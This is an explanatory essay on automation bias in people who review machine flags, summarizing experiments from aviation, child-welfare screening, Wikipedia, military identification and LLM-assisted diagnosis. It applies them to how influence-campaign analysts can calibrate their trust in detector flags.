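Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, such as banning a fan club because a detector gave it a high score. A reviewer makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, an analyst might overlook a troll farm that they would have noticed without a detector.

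### A cockpit aid that was usually right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the plane passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended an action. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

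Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have exposed the mistake. Only one aided student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

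The aid still raised overall accuracy, from about 84 correct responses to 89. But it was right on 88 of the 100 events, so students who also had perfect instruments did hardly better than if they had always followed its advice. A moderation team could likewise have good average accuracy while its reviewers add almost nothing to the detector's decisions.

The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

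In a follow-up, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and having a second person made no significant difference to either type of error. In each pair, the co-pilot watched the same screen as the pilot and also had multiplication problems to solve. Two analysts who start from the same flag and dashboard are in a similar position, so the result is more relevant to them than to analysts who examine the accounts separately.

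### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments of this kind and attributes the errors mainly to attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. In the flight simulator, the joystick needed constant attention, while the automation seemed to be taking care of the gauges.

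Moving attention this way is fairly sensible, because when an aid reports 94 of every 100 events, the student learns nothing new from most checks of the gauges. But the student cannot know in advance which six the aid will miss. Errors of commission are harder to explain, because the person is already dealing with the event. They may skip the other evidence to save time, or look at it and give it too little weight.

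The task competing for a campaign analyst's attention is usually the rest of the queue. An analyst with 40 flags waiting is likely to spend less time on cases that already look settled, those with high scores and persuasive explanations.

According to a set of NASA slides, a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and causes greater problems when it fails. If that applies here, a finished case file from an AI agent should save an analyst more time than a score alone, but leave them less able to recover when the file is wrong.

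### Distrust, false alarms and rare targets

People can also rely on a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would later perform, and to choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person.

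Both kinds of mistake have contributed to deaths in military operations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Such accidents have several causes, so they can't show how common either mistake is.

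Frequent false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. This strategy works badly for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose an analyst receives 45 flagged groups, nine of which are campaigns, and therefore investigates one group in five, or nine in total. If the analyst picks them at random, they will find about two of the campaigns and ignore the other seven.

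Rarity also causes misses. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, because they tended to give up sooner.

This matters for the random checks of unflagged accounts, where campaign accounts are far rarer than one in 100. In the earlier sampling example, careful reviewers found six campaign accounts, which implied that the detector had missed about 300. Reviewers who overlooked 30% of them would find about four, and the estimate would fall to about 210, so the platform would think its detector was better than it is.

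### Which mistake to expect

These experiments suggest that the likely mistake depends on the precision of the flags:

| Precision of the flags | What reviewers experience | Mistake to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or higher | Checking a flag almost never changes the decision | Following the few wrong flags |
| About 50% | Right and wrong flags are equally common | Either, depending on the evidence and the reviewer's skill |
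| 20% or lower | Most investigations lead nowhere | Dismissing real campaigns |

The boundaries are rough because nobody seems to have measured them for campaign analysts. The general pattern at the top of the table has better evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that reported significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

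Errors of omission can occur however precise the detector is, because they concern accounts without a flag. They may also become harder to avoid as the detector improves. If recall rises from 90% to 99%, the number of unflagged campaign accounts falls by nine-tenths, so a reviewer who samples unflagged accounts has even less reason to expect a campaign account among them.

The number of wrongful removals is a poor guide to how carefully reviewers work. At 95% precision, five of every 100 flags are wrong, and a reviewer who followed 65% of the wrong flags, as the students did, would make about three wrongful removals. At 20% precision, 80 of every 100 flags are wrong, so a much more skeptical reviewer who followed only 10% of them would still make eight.

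The cost calculation for sorting flags assumed that reviewers have the same error rate on every case, but that rate probably changes with the flags they receive. If a platform automatically removes accounts with a probability above 0.95, its reviewers don't see the flags that would most encourage them to stop checking. The remaining queue has lower precision, so reviewers get more practice at rejecting flags but are also more likely to tire of false alarms.

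### Screeners who overrode a faulty score

Child-welfare hotline workers make decisions closer to a campaign analyst's, because the evidence is incomplete and a mistake in either direction can do serious harm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they decide whether to send a report of suspected abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being placed outside the home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

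A technical fault then caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to examine how workers responded to mistakes in real cases. It would have been unethical to create such mistakes on purpose.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory mark, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But they did not always follow it. They sent 66% of all the cases it marked as mandatory for investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

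The workers therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken marks, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. The students rejected only about a third of the wrong instructions. But the workers also rejected about a third of all marks, most of which were presumably correct, so only part of their success came from recognizing the mistaken ones.

The call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underscored ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had apparently noticed signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

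De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The workers could still listen to what the caller said and look up the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also gave them a score without an explanation, so they had no summary to read instead of the records. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers could not test them because every worker had the same tool and records.

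Campaign analysts may lack some of these advantages. An outside researcher might have no login data to check a detector's list of accounts against, and a new analyst may never have searched for campaigns without software. The Allegheny study also counts a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the model should have produced. A detector that flags sincere activists because they post at the same time is working as designed, and that kind of mistake may be harder to notice.

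Overriding a machine doesn't always improve the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize research on American courts where judges overrode recommendations of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Analysts could introduce a similar bias if they reject a flag because the accounts seem to belong to people like themselves.

### What a colored mark did on Wikipedia

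On Wikipedia, volunteers who patrol recent changes can turn on a tool that puts colored marks next to suspicious edits. A model estimates the probability that each edit is damaging, and a mark appears when that probability passes a threshold. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used these thresholds to measure the effect of a mark across 23 language editions.

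The researchers reasoned that an edit just above a threshold is about as likely to be damaging as one just below it. If editors undo many more edits just above the threshold than just below it, the mark is probably the cause. The table shows the estimated share of English Wikipedia edits that editors undid within 48 hours.

| Mark | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
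| "Maybe damaging" | 6% | 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | 25% | 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 73% | 80% |

At the two lower thresholds, the mark roughly doubled or tripled an edit's chance of removal. The figures for the highest threshold are less reliable because some editions have bots that automatically undo edits at that level.

Patrollers may have read marked edits properly and found real damage, while nobody read similar edits without a mark, so this increase does not prove that they followed the mark blindly. To look for mistakes, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor restored an edit that somebody had undone. Among undone edits by unregistered users, the share restored fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%, and at the highest one, from 3.33% to 2.92%. They found no clear change at the lowest threshold or among registered users without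 a profile page.

The marks therefore led to many more removals without raising the share that other editors disputed. The number of disputed removals could still rise because editors undid so many more edits. For unregistered users at the "likely damaging" threshold, the figures imply an increase from about 10 to 14 per 1,000 edits. Disputes are also an imperfect measure of mistakes, because most wrongly removed edits may never attract a third editor, and an editor who sees the same mark may be less willing to defend a good edit.

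The marks also changed whose edits patrollers scrutinized. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, where edits had no mark, patrollers undid 33.5% of edits by unregistered users but only 15.5% of edits with similar scores by registered users. Just above it, where edits were marked, the shares were 50.2% and 44.5%, so most of the gap disappeared. This suggests that the marks led patrollers to notice edits by registered users that they would otherwise have missed.

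Newer registered users, however, did worse. At the lowest threshold, a mark raised the removal rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for users without a profile page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for users who had one. Patrollers may have already suspected newcomers and treated the mark as confirmation. An analyst could make the same mistake with a flagged account that has no photo and a short history, though many sincere people have accounts like that.

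### Advice about friendly and enemy aircraft

The experiments closest to security work tested people's judgments about aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a plane belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

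People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI recommendations. The share peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But changing an answer is often right, so these percentages don't measure how often people relied on AI too much.

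The researchers also described each source of advice as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Participants were more likely to change their answer when they read that the source was extensively tested. But the researchers had chosen at random which recommendations would be right, so the description was unrelated to accuracy. A vendor's claim that its detector is more than 90% accurate could influence analysts in the same way, even if the detector is much less accurate for the country they are studying.

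In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as this comparison group. They did so nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested as when it was not, but whether the source was human or AI made little difference. The comparison group responded about equally to all the descriptions.

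Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may have helped. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task, so they had less reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the planes correctly, while the comparison group identified only 52%, little better than guessing. The cadets also took the test three years after the comparison group, when language models had become widely known.

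### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

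People and AI working together tended to be more accurate than either alone when the people were the more accurate of the two to begin with, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

Suppose a detector classifies 80% of groups correctly, an analyst classifies 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 groups, they would both classify about 56 correctly and about six incorrectly. They would disagree on the other 38, with the detector correct on about 24 and the analyst on about 14.

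The pair gets 80 groups right if the analyst always sides with the detector, 75 if the analyst settles disagreements by tossing a coin, and 94 if the analyst settles every disagreement correctly. To beat the detector, the analyst has to settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly, or about 63%, despite being the less accurate of the two. The analyst can do this only by recognizing the kinds of cases the detector is likely to get wrong.

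When analysts are more accurate than the detector, their natural tendency to prefer their own judgment already gives good results. They can do even better by accepting the detector's answer in the few cases where it points to something they missed.

The example assumes that the analyst forms an independent opinion. If the analyst sees the flag first and it influences them, they will share more of the detector's mistakes and disagree with it less often, so the pair will have fewer chances to correct an error.

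This evidence suggests that people add most when they have information the detector lacks. For example, an analyst who interviews the organizers of a protest can learn something that comparing posting times would not reveal. If the analyst only judges whether a network graph is dense enough, using the same graph as the detector, they will probably make the result worse.

### Advice from language models

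A language model can give a reviewer a fluent argument as well as a score. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They averaged 73% on diagnostic score, compared with 85% for the other half.

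All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The training evidently didn't protect them fully, but without an untrained group, we can't tell whether it helped. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from the lack of good advice on three cases rather than from bad advice misleading the doctors.

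Evidence on content moderators is thinner. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese et al., 2024) found that professional moderators often ignored general explanations of why a post broke the rules, while structured explanations cut their decision time by 7.4%. The time saved is useful, but it doesn't show whether the moderators caught more mistakes.

The closest evidence on covert campaigns still comes from the single rater who judged political posts one way without a model, then accepted the model's reasoning for a different judgment.

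Newer models make fewer mistakes than the models tested in most published experiments, which should improve the average decision. But the flight simulator results suggest that reviewers may be less prepared to notice errors when they are rare. If a model is wrong once in 200 cases instead of once in ten, a reviewer may go for weeks without finding an error.

### How much applies to campaign analysts

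Controlled studies of campaign analysts are scarce. There seem to be no published experiments in which analysts received deliberately wrong flags about groups of accounts, so nobody knows what share of wrong flags analysts would follow. Kahn and colleagues likewise describe behavioral research on automation bias in military settings as limited.

The general tendencies probably carry over to analysts, who have limited attention, as pilots and doctors do, and the same reasons to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. False alarms probably affect them too, and they probably also find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never appears.

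These percentages do not apply directly to campaign analysts. Students in the flight simulator had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge and no stake in the result. An analyst may spend days on a case and have to defend the conclusion to colleagues, and research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that accountability reduces automation bias. On the other hand, the students had gauges that were always right, while an analyst who doubts a flag usually has to weigh it against other uncertain evidence, such as a profile photo or a posting pattern.

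The effect of a flag may also depend on the type of judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where the answer is knowable in principle, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Judging whether accounts act together is more like a diagnosis, while judging whether a campaign will become important is a forecast. Analysts might therefore follow a machine too readily on the first question and dismiss it too quickly on the second, but no experiment has compared the two.

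Analysts also get much less feedback than the people in most of these experiments. A doctor may eventually learn what was wrong with a patient, but an analyst may never find out whether a removed network was really covert. Analysts can use a poor detector for years without noticing its mistakes, or distrust a good one because of a single embarrassing case. So they may rely on the detector's reputation, much as the people identifying aircraft relied on a sentence about how well the algorithm had been tested.

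## How analysts can learn how far to trust a flag

An analyst should trust a detector about as much as its results justify. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), call trust calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. The corresponding behavior, calibrated reliance, is following flags as often as their reliability in that kind of case warrants.

Trust should also be specific, according to Lee and See. For example, it is more useful for an analyst to know that a detector is good at finding copied English text but poor at finding synchronized posts in Azerbaijani than to know that it is "usually right".

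Calibrated reliance means using a flag's reliability as a starting point for judging how much other evidence is needed before accepting or rejecting it. It does not mean following 80% reliable flags four times out of five. An analyst who did that at random would be right 68% of the time, compared with 80% for one who followed every flag.

### Counting correct and wrong flags separately

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well analysts judge which flags to trust. Suppose 90 of 100 flags are correct. One analyst follows 81 of the correct flags and rejects eight of the ten wrong ones, making 89 correct decisions. A colleague who follows all 100 flags without reading them makes 90 correct decisions but catches none of the wrong flags.

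A team therefore needs to know what share of correct flags each analyst follows and what share of wrong flags they follow. The careful analyst's rates are 90% and 20%, and the colleague's are both 100%. If the first rate is low, the analyst relies on the detector too little. If the second is high, they rely on it too much. An analyst whose two rates are equal isn't telling correct flags from wrong ones.

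Researchers can measure more if people record a judgment before they see the machine's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the machine's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong.

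In the earlier example, the detector is right on 80 of 100 groups and the analyst is right on 70. They disagree on 38 groups, with the detector right on 24 and the analyst on 14. If the analyst switches to the detector's answer on 18 of the 24 and keeps their own answer on 10 of the 14, the two measures are 75% and 71%. Adding the 56 groups that both judged correctly, the analyst's final answers are right on 84 groups, more than either got right alone.

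Asking analysts how much they trust the detector is no substitute for measuring how they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments with objective measures of reliance and points out that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Twenty of the experiments used lay participants, so the evidence on experts is limited.

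Because a campaign team often doesn't know which flags were correct, it can calculate the rates only for cases settled by strong evidence, such as leaked documents or account holders proving their identity. Those are probably the easier cases, so the rates will look somewhat better than they would across the whole queue.

### What a score of 0.8 should mean

If a detector's scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the groups with a score near 0.8 turn out to be campaigns. A team can check this by investigating a random sample of groups from each range of scores and comparing the share that are campaigns with the scores.

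Suppose the team investigates 50 groups with scores near 0.8 and confirms 30 of them. A calibrated detector would produce a result that low only about once in 1,000 tries, so the scores are almost certainly too high. If the team instead investigates ten groups and confirms six, the share is still 60%, but a calibrated detector would produce a result that low about 12% of the time.

A model can make accurate predictions and still give misleading confidence scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a language model to classify reviews as positive or negative and found that its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, which they describe as common in neural networks. They corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which adjusts them to match the success rates in a separate set of labelled examples while keeping them in the same order.

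A useful score has to separate good flags from bad ones as well as be calibrated. If 1% of groups are campaigns, a detector that gives every group a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an analyst decide which groups to check. In Bansal and colleagues' sample of 50 beer reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews it was most confident about and 18 of the other 25, so people had good reason to check the less confident half more carefully.

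### Why old records mislead

A detector's scores can become badly miscalibrated within months if campaigns change tactics. Suppose that of every 100 groups with a score of 0.8, 80 are campaigns that copy text and 20 are ordinary groups that do the same. Three-quarters of the campaigns then start paraphrasing with a language model, and their scores drop. That leaves 20 campaigns and 20 ordinary groups at 0.8, so only half of the groups with that score are campaigns. Low scores now understate the chance that a group is a campaign, because the paraphrasing campaigns receive them too.

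Stampe and Grimme (2026), in *Piloting the Integration of AI-Driven Detection Methods to Counter Disinformation*, interviewed 14 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who analyze open sources or support those who do, including staff of armed forces, police and private monitoring firms. The interviews suggest that some signs of disinformation have become less reliable because adversaries adapted.

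A detector's calibration can also drift when campaigns don't change, because it depends on the base rate, the share of examined groups that are campaigns. Suppose a team calibrated its detector when that share was 10%. An election then brings in so many ordinary groups that the share falls to 1%. A pattern that used to justify a score of 0.8 now justifies only about 0.27.

Analysts also need a separate record for each signal. Suppose an analyst receives 100 flags, of which 20 are correct. Ten of the flags come from shared registration traces, and eight of those are correct. The other 90 come from posting times, and only 12 of those are correct. An analyst who has learned only that one flag in five is right will give the registration flags far too little attention.

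Language and region matter for the same reason. If 72 of 90 English flags were correct but only two of ten Azerbaijani ones, the overall figure of 74% is much too high for Azerbaijani. But ten flags are too few for a reliable estimate. A simple compromise is to add ten imaginary Azerbaijani flags with the overall success rate of 74%, which gives an estimate of 47%. As real cases accumulate, the imaginary ones affect the estimate less.

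Without some pooling of this kind, detailed records quickly become useless because each category contains too few cases. Five signals, ten languages and eight regions make 400 combinations, but Meta had exposed only a little over 200 influence operations by 2024.

### Evidence the flagger did not use

Once an analyst knows how reliable a flag is, they can work out how far new evidence should change their mind. For example, the earlier detector's flags had a precision of 31%, meaning that 31 of every 100 flagged accounts belonged to campaigns.

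The analyst checks whether an account shares registration traces with a known operation. Suppose half of campaign accounts do, but only 5% of ordinary accounts, so the evidence is ten times likelier if the account belongs to a campaign. If the detector did not use registration data, the analyst can multiply the odds by ten:

31 : 69 becomes 310 : 69, and 310 / (310 + 69) ≈ 82%

In the earlier cost example, a platform that could not review an account further should remove it if the probability was above 80%. This one piece of evidence would be just enough to justify removal.

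Finding no shared traces is also evidence. Half of campaign accounts have none, compared with 95% of ordinary ones, so the probability that a flagged account belongs to a campaign falls from 31% to about 19%.

Suppose the analyst instead sees that the account posts within seconds of several others. This adds little evidence because the detector flagged the account for its posting times, and nearly every flagged account shows the same pattern, even though it might be very rare among all accounts. If 95% of flagged campaign accounts and 90% of flagged ordinary accounts show it, the probability that the account belongs to a campaign rises from 31% to only 32%.

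The analyst should look for evidence that the flagger did not use. The 2022 investigators' guide by Smith and colleagues includes an example from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which studied accounts that Twitter had linked to China's government. Many of the accounts had once advertised things like Indonesian IT support, then suddenly switched to Chinese posts about the Hong Kong protests. A detector that compares posting times would not have used that history. Timestamps can also provide new evidence if the detector used only the gaps between posts. In the same investigation, accounts that claimed to be in many countries posted mostly during Beijing working hours.

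To follow this rule, the analyst has to know what the flagger used. That is fairly easy with a single detector but harder with an AI agent that has run a dozen queries.

It is especially tempting to trust a flag when tools agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were fairly priced, with advice from an AI system. Some participants saw only the system's overall advice. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photos and the technical specifications, both from the same model. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

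When the assessments agreed, seeing them made participants follow correct advice more often (80% of the time instead of 71%) but reject wrong advice less often (25% instead of 38%). When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made no difference. Participants had treated agreement as confirmation, although in this experiment it didn't indicate whether the advice was correct. An analyst could make the same mistake when two detectors agree but both rely on posting times.

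Research on cyberattacks suggests a similar remedy. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) considers an AI agent that investigates network traffic with several detection tools, some of which an attacker has corrupted. Comparing the tools' outputs statistically can't reveal which tools are reliable if the attacker has corrupted at least half of them in the same way. The researchers therefore added a check that the corruption could not affect, based on raw traffic data, and used it when the tools conflicted.

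### Making people think before they accept advice

Analysts can do this arithmetic only if they form their own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to encourage this, known as cognitive forcing. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient on 75% of the meals. The table shows the results for picking out the ingredient.

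| Condition | Correct on all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance considerably, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that participants also used correct advice slightly less. They rated the forced designs as more complex, too. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so the experiment supports forcing in general but not deciding first over the other two.

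In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. On average they then moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, and time pressure seemed to make them move further. By analogy, an analyst who thought a group had a 20% chance of being a campaign and then saw a score of 0.8 would end up at about 50%. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the person and makes different mistakes, but it becomes a problem if people move just as far when the AI is wrong.

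*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods were especially ineffective for participants who did not much enjoy thinking hard.

Milder prompts have done little better. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three with 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the language model was unsure about, and advice that only implied the answer. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally did not help people rely on the model appropriately. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

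Having analysts record a provisional judgment first is still useful, even if it does not make them less biased. Without that record, nobody can calculate how often they switched to correct advice or abandoned a correct judgment of their own. Writing down a probability and a reason takes only a few minutes on a case that needs hours of investigation.

### Explanations and when they help

Explaining a flag may not help an analyst spot a bad one. Bansal and colleagues tested AI explanations with 1,626 people on two sets of reviews and a set of law school admission questions, using cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

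The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explanations of the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, people did somewhat better with explanations when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were easy to see.

Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from about 70% to 75%. People rejected 40% of wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them, a difference too small to be meaningful.

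More acceptance can be good. Participants in that experiment rejected 31% of the advice, and more than two-thirds of what they rejected was correct. A persuasive explanation is a reasonable remedy when people reject too much good advice, but in a queue where only one flag in five is correct, the same explanation could lead analysts to accept many false flags.

Explanations are more useful when people can check them quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarizes an experiment in which citing sources reduced over-reliance on language models. A flagger that reports only that "these accounts spread a coordinated narrative" gives the analyst little to check. If it also links to the 12 posts with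 identical wording, the analyst can confirm the match in a minute, although the copying may still have an innocent explanation.

### Test cases, second reviewers and rival explanations

A platform could measure over-reliance most directly by planting known errors among its flags, such as groups of real activists with high scores. To measure under-reliance, it could add past campaigns with low scores. Analysts should know that tests happen but not which cases are tests, and the platform has to make sure that nobody removes the real activists.

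The main drawback of testing analysts with planted wrong flags is the time it takes. If an analyst follows four of 20 wrong flags, the best estimate of their error rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Testing five analysts on 20 cases each would give a range of about 13% to 29% for the whole team if the overall error rate were also 20%, but at two hours per case, it would take 200 hours. Old cases are also easy to recognize, and a new activist group may behave differently from the one in the test.

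In a blind second review, another analyst examines the same accounts without seeing the score or the first analyst's conclusion. Suppose each analyst would accept 90% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the platform acts only when both accept a flag, it acts on 81% of the correct flags and 4% of the wrong ones. A third person could settle disagreements. The analysts' mistakes are less likely to be independent if both start from the score.

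No published trials seem to have tested blind second review with campaign analysts. The closest evidence concerns ordinary second opinions, and it is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the methods that improved reliance, but Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right.

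Analysts can also list rival explanations before they decide, then ask what each one predicts. For a group of accounts that post seconds apart, the list might look like this:

| Evidence | Covert network | Fan club | People using the same posting app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts seconds apart | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Many accounts registered from one device | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| An open group where members plan their posts | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
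| The app's name in the post data | Possible | Possible | Almost certain |

The first row fits every explanation, so it can't help the analyst choose between them. The other rows show where to look next.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides some support for this approach. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller compared tools that recommend an answer with tools built around hypotheses. Performance was the same, but people who received recommendations accepted weaker evidence, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were just as susceptible as novices. The kind of mistake matters to a platform that considers a wrongful removal much worse than a missed account, even if the total number of mistakes stays the same.

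### When confirmed cases train the next detector

All of these records can be misleading if they contain only flagged cases. Suppose 60 of 100 campaigns synchronize their posts. The detector flags 54 of those 60 and two of the other 40, and investigators confirm all 56. Engineers then use the confirmed cases to train the next version.

In the new training data, 96% of the campaigns are synchronized, so the new detector learns to rely even more on timing. The 44 campaigns that nobody flagged may enter the data as examples of ordinary behavior, which would train the detector to ignore similar ones. When the team measures recall against its list of confirmed campaigns, the old detector scores 100%, although its true recall is 56%.

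One of Stampe and Grimme's interviewees, who worked at a police authority, described the same problem in predictive policing and called it "a vicious cycle". If the police monitor an area more closely, they find more violations there, which seems to justify monitoring it even more.

Analysts' mistakes can make the training data worse. If 31 of 100 flags are correct and analysts follow 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, they will confirm about 28 real campaigns and 14 false ones. A third of the "confirmed" cases will be wrong, and the next detector trained on them will learn to repeat those mistakes. Its measured precision may even improve, because analysts who make the same errors will keep confirming its wrong flags.

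Random checks of unflagged accounts are the most general way to find what the detector misses, but using campaigns that outsiders discover takes less work. If journalists and other companies report 20 campaigns, and the detector had already flagged eight of them, its recall on those campaigns is 40%. Its recall across all campaigns may be lower if outsiders tend to notice the same conspicuous campaigns as the detector. The team should keep some of the reported campaigns out of the training data so that it can test the next version of the detector on them.

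The team should also record how it reached each label. A campaign that investigators confirmed through payments or leaked documents is a much better training example than one they confirmed from the same network graph the detector used. If an analyst runs out of time before resolving a case, its label should stay "unresolved" rather than become "ordinary."

### What investigators already do

The habits investigators recommend to each other are mostly about evidence. In the guide by Smith and colleagues, Elise Thomas of ISD tells analysts to actively seek evidence that could disprove their hypothesis and to ask whether the activity might be authentic. She warns that people behave unusually during crises, when many join a platform or return to old accounts. Members of Twitter's investigations team treat timing as a lower-confidence clue and combine it with other evidence.

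Thomas also advises analysts to understand what their tools measure. Her example is CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that might have reported 342 shares of a link. It counted only shares by Pages, public groups and verified profiles, so ordinary users could have shared the link thousands more times.

Many users of such tools don't examine them this closely. Most of the fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) had given little thought to how their software found claims worth checking, and some of the others had developed their own theories. This is fairly low-risk for fact-checkers, because a missed claim usually does little damage and they can compare several tools. It would be more worrying in someone deciding whether to remove 200 accounts.

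Stampe and Grimme's interviewees wanted "multi-layered filtering", which lets them examine the same data from several angles. This helps them find independent evidence, as long as the layers don't all depend on the same signal. They did not yet widely use more advanced methods, such as clustering and analysis with language models, partly because of limited resources.

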